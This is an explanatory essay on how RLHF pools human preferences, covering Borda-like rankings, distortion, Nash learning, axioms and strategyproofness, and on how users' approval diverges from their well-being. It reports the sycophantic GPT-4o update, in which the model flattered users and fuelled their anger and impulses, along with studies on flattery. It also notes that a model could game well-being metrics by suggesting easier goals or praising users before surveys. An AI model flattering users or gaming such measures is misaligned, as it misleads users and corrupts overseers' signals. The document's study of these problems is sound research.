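At the best fit, the scores predict exactly as many wins for each option as it actually had. If they predicted too few wins for some option, raising its score would improve the fit. Suppose the developers draw both options in every comparison independently from the same pool, in which option *y* has probability μ(y). With plenty of data, the best-fitting scores then satisfy, for every option *x*,

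sum over all options *y* of μ(y) × σ(r(x) − r(y)) = average win rate of *x*

where a comparison of *x* with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every option, so an option with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score.

Ranking options by their average win rate is a form of the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. Gölz and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with noticing the link to RLHF. If RLHF is allowed to depart far enough from the reference policy, it picks the Borda winner. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the reward model, gives the same result in this setting.

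Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo always choose the option that is better for them. Ana ranks the options C, A, B, Ben ranks them A, B, C, and Cleo ranks them B, C, A. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so RLHF gives all three the same score.

The result changes if people sometimes choose the worse option. Suppose that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with their welfare numbers as the scores:

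| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| B over C | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| C over A | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

C now wins 55% of its comparisons on average, B 52% and A 42%. RLHF therefore ranks the options C, B, A, which is also their order by total welfare. The fitted scores are about 0.14 for C, 0.07 for B and −0.21 for A. If the reference policy gives each option a one-third chance and λ is 0.1, the trained policy chooses C 67% of the time, B 31% and A 2%.

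No set of scores can match all three pooled rates. The fitted scores predict that people will choose C over B 52% of the time, but in the actual comparisons B wins 54% of the time.

### What the noise reveals

The noisy choices led to a better decision than the perfectly reliable ones because they reflect how much each person cares. Cleo would lose 4 points if A were chosen over B, while Ana and Ben would each gain 1. A reliable vote counts all three equally, so A wins two to one. With noise, Cleo almost never picks A by mistake, while Ana and Ben each pick B about a quarter of the time, which puts B slightly ahead.

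When the gap between two options is small relative to the noise, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so σ(t) is about 1/2 + t/4. Averaging people's choice probabilities then amounts to averaging their gains and losses, so a large enough number of very noisy choices will rank options almost exactly as total welfare does.

This only works if a point of welfare has the same effect on everyone's choices. Suppose Ben chooses more carefully, so one point affects his answers as much as four points affect the others'. His welfare hasn't changed, but B now wins 52% of its comparisons, C 49% and A 48%, so RLHF picks B. The fitting procedure can't distinguish someone who chooses more consistently from someone with more at stake. RLHF therefore makes an interpersonal comparison based on how consistently people choose.

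### How much pooling can lose

Even if everyone's choices are equally noisy, pooling them may not identify the option with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity they call distortion. It is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

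In the model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a user picks *x* over *y* is σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). The parameter β measures how decisive people are. At β = 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 99.3% of the time. There is no limit on the number of users, but each may answer only one question.

Under these conditions, no method can guarantee a distortion below

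(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. For large β this is about β/2, and at β = 5 it is 2.53.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose β is 5 and there are thousands of options, one of which is special. About 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from the special option and 0 from the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special option and 0.01 from each of the others. The special option's average utility is then about 0.025, against 0.010 for any other. But the answers split 50–50 for every pair of options, because the few users' strong preference for the special option exactly offsets everyone else's weak preference against it. Even with unlimited data, nobody could find the special option except by guessing.

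The distortion arises because the logistic curve flattens out. An enthusiast's preference is 100 times as strong as anyone else's, but it moves the choice probability only about 39 times as far from 50%, so the distortion is 100/39, or about 2.5. With smaller β, people's choices stay on the straighter part of the curve, and the bound approaches 1, which means no loss. As β grows, choices become more predictable and contain less information about intensity.

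If each user answers several questions, an elaborate method could spot the enthusiasts, because they choose the special option every time it comes up. The bound still applies to any method that rarely picks an option that loses a majority vote against each of the others, including most voting rules that theorists recommend.

RLHF has higher distortion than the bound even without a limit on how far it can depart from the reference policy. When comparisons come from independent draws, its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound. At β = 5, the formulas give a distortion between about 3.5 and 6.4.

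### Nash learning

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the bound exactly. It sets up a game between two policies instead of assigning scores to responses. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff depends on how often people prefer that response to the other policy's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing alone. Without a closeness limit, the method matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which selects an option, or a random mixture of options, that no other option beats on average.

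The guarantee has a short proof. At equilibrium, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the policy π* with the highest average utility. If π* were vastly better, people would choose it more than half the time. To turn this into a number, Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines. A user's gain from one response over another raises its win probability by at most β/4 per unit of utility, and a loss lowers it by at least β × ℓ per unit, where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Averaging over users gives

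win rate of π against π* − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(π)/4 − ℓ × U(π*))

where U is average utility. The left side is at least 0 at equilibrium, so U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound. The argument holds for any reference policy, any closeness limit and any way of choosing which pairs to compare.

Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it can still make a worse choice than RLHF. In the noisy version of the three-person example, B wins 51% of the pooled choices against A and 54% against C, so Nash learning picks B. RLHF picks C, which has higher total welfare. Nash learning loses a sixteenth of the possible welfare here, far less than in the worst case.

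### When the reference policy gets in the way

RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to a reference model. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. One user in 2,000 gets a utility of 1 from *b* and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from *c*, 0.1 from *a* and nothing from *b*. The average utility of *a* is 200 times that of *b*, and users pick *a* over *b* in 73% of comparisons.

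But suppose *c* appears in the comparison data 10,000 times as often as *a* or *b*. The scores of *a* and *b* then depend almost entirely on how they do against *c*. Both nearly always lose, but *b* wins 0.05% of the time, because a few people like it very much, and *a* wins only 0.04%. The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*. This would do no harm if the policy could choose *c*, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never produces *c*, the closeness limit rules it out, and RLHF picks *b*, which gives about 1/200 of the utility of *a*.

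Even without a restrictive closeness limit, the loss can be unlimited if developers don't draw the two options in a comparison independently. Suppose people mostly compare neighbouring options in a long chain. The first option gives each of three equally large groups a utility of 0.333. The second gives one group nothing and the other two 0.488 each. At β = 5, the second option wins 51% of comparisons with the first, although average utility is slightly lower, at 0.325. Each further option takes everything from a group that has the most and divides slightly less than that amount between the other two, so it narrowly beats the option before it. The scores rise along the chain while average utility falls towards zero, and RLHF picks the last option.

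Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, fits the same kind of model and deliberately samples new and highly ranked systems more often. The top-ranked system may not be the most useful on average.

These examples show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The exponential loss requires a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Developers could avoid that mismatch by having people compare responses drawn from the reference policy, but nobody has worked out how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time, so it leaves out errors in generalising from one prompt to another. It measures only average utility, so a method with no distortion could still leave a minority badly off. Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility necessary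 but not sufficient for successful alignment.

### Unanimity and majority

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, the scores reproduce that ranking.

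Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward model fitted to people's choices can violate a unanimous preference. Their result concerns linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a one-person example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

Suppose that person's utility is half of a response's first feature plus all of its second. Response *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (0, 0) and *c* has (−0.01, 0.01), so their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and the person slightly prefers *c* to *b*. Suppose also that a reward model fitted to this person's comparisons must have squared weights that add up to 1. Putting nearly all the weight on the first feature best fits the comparisons of *a* with *b* and of *a* with *c*, while the comparison of *c* with *b* barely affects the fit. The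 best weights are about (1, 0.004), which give *c* a score of about −0.01 and *b* a score of 0. The reward model therefore ranks *b* above *c*, even though the only person it was supposed to represent prefers *c*.

With several people, the same thing can happen without an explicit limit on the weights. If two people disagree about a pair of responses, a large difference in score fits one person's choice badly, so disagreements keep the weights small. The fit then loses accuracy on small differences that everyone agrees on in order to match larger ones.

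This also matters when written principles guide the comparisons, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, in which case a response could score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their parameters. Changing the data can restore it for linear models. The fitted model respects every unanimous preference if at least two voters differ and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction of the feature space equally often. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but covering all directions equally is an idealisation, and majority consistency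 can fail even then.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and enforce the axioms directly. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed system could use only the linear part. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

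They tested this on data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements about a topic under deliberation. The usual Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. With the penalised method, the linear part reversed only 0.4% and 1.7%. The researchers fitted both methods to these same comparisons, so the figures don't show how well either would do on new responses.

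Neither axiom helps with Ana, Ben and Cleo, who don't all agree on any pair and whose majority preferences form a cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues break cycles by dropping majority preferences. Dropping any one of the three would break this cycle, but each choice leaves a different option on top. Majority axioms also don't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. In the noisy version of the example, B wins every pairwise comparison, so majority consistency requires ranking B first, even though C has the higher total welfare.

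### Why exaggeration pays

If more decisive answers count for more, people have a reason to sound more decisive than they are. Suppose Ben deliberately stops making mistakes and always picks A over B, A over C and B over C. B then wins 52% of its pooled comparisons, while A and C each win about 49%. The choice changes from C to B, which raises Ben's welfare from 4 to 5. If Ana and Cleo then do the same, the noise disappears along with the information about who cares most, and all three options tie again.

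Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When annotators' choices follow Bradley–Terry models and their labels go into one pool, any annotator can gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences, and exaggerating more always helps more. They also cite Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study annotators who manipulate noisy labels and propose fitting a separate model to each annotator and taking the median, which leaves annotators little to gain from manipulation.

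A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues reformulate the problem to find such procedures and work out their trade-offs.

### Impact space

They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action, as in a linear reward model. Person *n*'s weights are θₙ. The system chooses between two answers to each question *z*, and α_z lists the differences between the answers' features. A model with weights θ picks the first answer with probability σ(α_z · θ), where the dot means multiplying each feature difference by its weight and adding the results.

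Person *n*'s gain, compared with answering every question by coin toss, is the average over questions of (α_z · θₙ) × (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2). The person's weights are the same for every question, so we can take them outside the average:

gain to person *n* = θₙ · ψ, where ψ = the average over questions of α_z × (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)

The list of numbers ψ is the model's *impact*. It contains everything about the model that matters for anyone's welfare, and each person's gain is linear in it. The model's weights affect welfare through the logistic curve, so they are awkward to optimise directly. The achievable impacts form a much simpler set, a convex shape with flat sides and corners, and each impact inside it corresponds to a single setting of the model's relevant weights. A designer can therefore choose the best impact first and then find the model that produces it.

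Wojtowicz and colleagues measure social welfare as a weighted sum of individual gains, which they justify with Harsanyi's theorem. Maximising this sum is a linear optimisation problem whose solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, where the model always gives the better answer to each question.

Suppose the system is equally likely to face a choice between A and B, between B and C, or between A and C. To maximise total welfare, it picks B over A, and C over either A or B. Compared with choosing by coin toss, Ana gains 1 point on average, Cleo gains 0.67 and Ben loses 0.67, for a total gain of 1.

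### Limits on harm

A designer who doesn't want Ben to lose that much can add a floor under each person's gain. Each floor is also linear in the impact, so the problem remains easy to solve. The solution also maximises a weighted sum of gains in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight.

If nobody in the example may lose more than a third of a point, the best system picks B over C. Ana and Ben then each lose a third of a point, Cleo gains 1.33, and the total gain falls to 0.67. If nobody may lose anything, every permitted system leaves everyone exactly as well off as coin tosses would.

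Other linear constraints can express other views about fairness. For example, one allows a person to lose something if society gains enough in return. Another limits how much the system may reduce everyone else's welfare to accommodate one person.

### The price of honesty

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a procedure is strategyproof if it settles each question by a vote and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. A person's report then affects only which side they support on each question, so exaggerating has no effect and switching sides can't help them. One such procedure is a random dictatorship, which chooses a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. A single model can reproduce this procedure's effects on everyone's welfare to any desired accuracy, so developers don't need to keep a separate model for each person.

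Ordinary RLHF is closely related to this. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the fitted model answers questions with its Bradley–Terry probabilities and is not trained further to maximise reward. If it is asked the same mix of questions as the annotators were, it has the same impact as picking a random annotator for each question and copying one of that annotator's noisy answers. When annotators make no mistakes and everyone has the same share of the labels on every question, this procedure is a random dictatorship, so RLHF becomes strategyproof.

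Strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare, because the votes don't record how much people care. In the three-person example, a random dictatorship leaves everyone as well off as coin tosses would, so it captures none of the possible gain of 1. RLHF with noisy answers captures 0.14. In general, a random dictatorship can lose any share of the achievable welfare. The loss is greatest when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

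Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how much it loses on real choices from four sources: which patient should receive a kidney, which recipients should get donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash (the Moral Machine project), and which of a language model's responses is better (the Community Alignment dataset). They fitted a set of weights to each participant's choices and calculated everyone's welfare from those weights.

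| Source | Accuracy in predicting a participant's other choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 88% | 0.66 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | 75% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Food donation | 80% | 0.52 | 31% |
| Moral Machine | 60% | 0.41 | 42% |

The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so 1 means unanimity and 0 means an even split. The loss is smaller where people agree more. None of the four sources contained the extreme pattern that makes the loss unlimited. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable, because it calculates a person's welfare from weights that predict only 60% of that person's choices.

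Among the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data, some ended up worse off than they would have been under coin tosses, whether the system maximised total welfare, used RLHF or followed a random dictatorship. Minimum welfare guarantees removed these harms but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that loss.

All of these results depend on the assumption that utility is linear in the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this assumption by adding squared features. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where treating people's utilities as linear lost about 1% of the achievable welfare.

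The calculations also use the Bradley–Terry model's interpersonal comparison, so people who answer more consistently have more influence on the total. A designer can correct for this by weighting people differently in the sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting these weights and the floors gives the designer power over everyone else. They add that ordinary RLHF already involves such a choice, because choosing who labels the data determines whose preferences count.

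## When users' approval and users' well-being diverge

Pooling people's comparisons serves their welfare only if each person tends to approve of what is good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after users in a trial seemed to like it, but withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

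Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The usual checks didn't stop the launch. The model did well on standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, though the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, as the new training signal did, and so would favour any flattery that the signal had rewarded.

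The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so the change helps only if people eventually notice how a flattering answer has harmed them.

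### Flattery in a single conversation

Neither of OpenAI's accounts measures what the update did to people's lives, but several experiments have tested the effects of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk to GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. One version of the model had instructions to treat the person's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified.

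People who talked to the flattering version rated its responses 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. On a 7-point scale, they also rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The other version was critical, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Being less willing to apologise also isn't necessarily bad for the user, since most of the harm may fall on the person who doesn't get the apology.

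Approval can also diverge from accuracy without any detectable harm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on everyday tasks. When a simulated user kept arguing for other answers, a version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and in another, 198 people each got feedback from one version on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so modest effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

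Even sycophantic advice can improve decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. People said which way they were leaning and then made the decision, either alone or after chatting with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI, and on questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest.

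### Weeks of conversation

Longer trials are a better guide to welfare. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had none. For the neutral AI, a second step removed validating language from the model's replies, so the study could compare sycophancy with a neutral baseline rather than only with criticism.

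The sycophantic group felt better and more understood after their conversations than the neutral group, and found the conversations more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, or a fifth of a standard deviation). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group, and their intellectual humility and general mood did not differ significantly. The conversations dealt with questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery is especially likely to matter.

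In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say their chosen AI understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a model tried to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the aloof ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Preference training usually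 relies on first impressions, which in this case overstated how much more engaging people would find the friendly versions a month later.

Users of the friendly versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. Yet after a month, their emotional health did not differ detectably from that of people with aloof versions (estimated effect 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and neither did their social health.

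People can follow an AI system's advice without benefiting from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British participants talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, but their well-being had improved no more than that of the hobby group.

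Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. The review also cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented AI companion reported better well-being than students without one. In another study, however, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did.

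### How much flattery people want

In a choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people preferred sycophancy to neutrality, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an ordinary model more sycophantic lowered its ratings for usefulness and enjoyment. Naveed and Fain found that extra sycophancy did not improve ratings, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' study liked moderately friendly models best. These results are compatible if approval rises with warmth and agreement until they reach roughly the level of ordinary chatbots, then flattens or falls. A system that maximised approval would then limit its flattery, but the amount users like best might not be best for their well-being.

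One person's mistaken approval can decide the outcome for a group. Suppose Cleo, asked straight after a pleasant conversation, ranks option A first, even though it leaves Cleo with a welfare of only 1. Ana and Ben still rank the options by their own welfare. All three then prefer A to B, and Ben and Cleo prefer A to C. A system that follows unanimous and majority preferences must choose A, which has the lowest total welfare.

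### Training on well-being instead

One response is to change what the training rewards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They intend it for conversations about relationships, habits and hard decisions. Preference training can remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result immediately.

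One proposal is to measure outcomes such as less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs over days, weeks or longer. Users could ask the AI to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Companies would contact consenting users later, first to evaluate the system and then, if the measures prove valid, to train it.

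The main technical obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier replies led to a later result. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The one that needs the fewest resources scores individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The one that needs the most compares whole conversations by how they turned out. The third, which falls between them, uses a second model to predict the outcome of an unfinished conversation and rewards replies that improve the predicted outcome.

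If Φ is the predicted outcome and γ is the discount factor, the bonus for a reply is

γ × Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before it)

With γ = 1, a reply that raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.7 earns a bonus of 0.3. Adding up the discounted bonuses for a whole conversation cancels the intermediate predictions. If Φ is set to zero after the conversation ends, the total is minus the first prediction, which no reply can change. The bonuses therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most. They also can't fix a bad final measure, because the system still learns to maximise it.

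In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for AI that supports flourishing, which they take to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. Some developers already design chatbots with well-being in mind. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, combines short conversations with exercises drawn from well-being research.

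### What the instruments measure

Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires. In the first, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate their agreement with five statements about their life as a whole from 1 to 7, giving a total between 5 and 35. Because people apply their own standards, the researcher doesn't have to decide what a good life contains. But someone who has learned to expect little may score highly, and one helpful conversation is unlikely to change a person's view of their whole life much.

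The PERMA Profiler scores positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment separately, so it can show that an AI companion improved someone's mood while weakening their friendships. A single overall rating would hide this. But the separate scores don't establish how much improvement in mood would make up for a lost friendship. A developer who averages them treats a one-point gain in positive emotion as offsetting a one-point loss in relationships, and nothing in the answers justifies that equal weighting.

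Experience sampling prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. It relies less on memory than the questionnaires do and can show whether a good mood after a conversation lasts until the evening. Kirk and colleagues similarly measured people's mood just before and after each conversation. Friendly versions raised mood by about 2.5 points more than aloof ones on a 100-point scale, though this advantage shrank over the month. Momentary ratings capture little of the benefit of a difficult conversation that later saves a marriage, unless sampling continues long enough to include the better months that follow.

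Follow-up regret is more specific, since a researcher can ask about a particular decision, but people never see how the alternative would have turned out. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more certain they had been right, so it could even reduce regret about a bad decision. It also matters what people are asked about. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) included a regret measure in a five-day trial of relationship advice from AI, but it concerned the information people had disclosed, not whether the advice had served them well.

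On all these scales, one person's 5 may be another's 7. Tracking each person's change over time removes constant differences, and random assignment balances them between large groups. Neither helps if the AI changes how people use the scale. Lower social satisfaction in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues might mean that people's relationships got worse or that a consistently understanding chatbot raised their standards. The researchers favour the second explanation. The sycophantic group felt nearly as well understood by the AI as by other people, and after the analysis controlled for that gap, the direct effect on social satisfaction was no longer significant.

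### Delay and attribution

Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, whereas a change in someone's life may take months to appear and have many causes. Luettgau and colleagues asked people who had followed GPT-4o's advice whether it had made them feel better. They rated the advice's value about one point higher, on a 5-point scale, than people who had not followed it. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, so it may not show that the advice worked. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

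*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused the change.

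Akbulut and colleagues compared AI systems that used personal information with one that did not. They found that repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it. A developer who introduced personalisation and watched ratings change over the following week could easily mistake the effect of repeated use for an effect of personalisation.

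Randomised trials can solve the attribution problem for a whole system, but they need to be large. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.05, which the emotional health result of Kirk and colleagues doesn't rule out, takes about 6,300. An effect that small could still matter for a product like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users when the sycophantic update came out, according to OpenAI. Even a large enough trial would show only whether one version of the system was better than another, not which replies made the difference.

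### Averages of happiness

Even if researchers solved all of these problems, they would need further assumptions to tell from ordinary survey answers which of two groups is happier on average, as the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

For example, suppose a survey asks Ana, Ben and Cleo whether their happiness is low, middling or high, where welfare of 0 to 3 counts as low, 4 to 6 as middling and 7 to 10 as high. Under A they answer middling, middling and low respectively, under B they all answer middling, and under C they answer high, middling and low. The researcher has to turn these answers into numbers before adding them up.

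| Numbers for low, middling, high | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

B and C tie if the steps between answers are equal. C wins if the top step is larger than the others, and B wins if it is smaller. All three sets of numbers preserve the order of the answers, so we can't tell from the survey which set is right.

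Researchers often deal with this by assuming that the answers reflect an underlying level of happiness that follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose the first group has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the first group looks happier on average. The survey answers fit just as well if each person's true happiness is e^h, where h is their level on the original scale, because this change leaves everyone in the same order. But the average of e^h is e^(mean + variance/2), which is about 2.01 for the first group and 2.05 for the second, so the second group now looks happier.

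Bond and Lang show that if two bell curves differ in both mean and spread, a rescaling can always reverse which one has the higher mean. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how survey answers correspond to happiness, for instance that each step on the survey scale represents an equal amount. The assumption may be reasonable, but the answers themselves don't establish it. Random assignment doesn't avoid the problem, since an AI system could change the spread of happiness as well as the average.

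Researchers can avoid assuming that the steps on a scale are equal by counting how many people cross a fixed threshold. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a similar share of each group, about 6–8%, moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety symptoms. This method leaves out every change that doesn't cross the threshold.

### The case for preferences

All this makes people's own choices look more attractive as a target. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and have the strongest interest in their own well-being. A questionnaire captures little of what someone knows about their marriage or job.

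Some of the evidence supports Mill. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study rated extra flattery as less useful, and those in Kirk and colleagues' study came to like aloof models more over the month and friendly ones less. People can correct their first impressions, so approval may be a better guide to well-being after a month than after a minute. Choosing the sycophantic AI is also not necessarily a mistake, because feeling understood may be valuable in itself.

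Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that AI designed for flourishing can become paternalistic by steering everyone towards a narrow set of values. They want users and communities to decide what the system aims for. In response to the same objection, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the mode and overrule the AI, which briefly explains any disagreement. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

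These safeguards make the target depend on users' preferences again. Suppose Ben asks for a coach in January, and one night in March tells it to stop arguing and agree with him. His two preferences now conflict, and if he can overrule the coach, the system follows the later one. An optional mode also helps only those who turn it on, and the people most drawn to flattery may be the least likely to do so.

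A system can also raise a well-being score without making anyone's life better. If training rewards progress towards goals, the AI can suggest easier goals. If training rewards satisfaction, the AI can praise users just before the survey arrives. The average also rises if unhappy users leave without answering. Anderson and colleagues propose explicit limits on manipulation. A company could also keep some well-being measures out of training and use them only as a check. In the GPT-4o episode, by contrast, users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to launch.

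### Where the theories of welfare disagree

Choosing a measure of well-being partly means choosing a theory of well-being. Experience sampling is closest to hedonism because it records how people feel as they go about their lives. The Satisfaction with Life Scale suits desire theories because it lets people judge their lives by what they want from life. The PERMA Profiler resembles an objective list because its designers chose the components of well-being in advance.

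Suppose someone enjoys talking to a sycophantic AI, wants to continue, and gradually finds their friends less satisfying. A hedonist would weigh the person's pleasant experiences against the unpleasant ones. A desire theorist would ask what the person wants, perhaps after learning about the effect on their friendships. An objective-list theorist might count the weaker friendships as a loss even if the person felt fine about them. Even if a large trial measured all these changes precisely, the three could still disagree about whether the AI had benefited the person.

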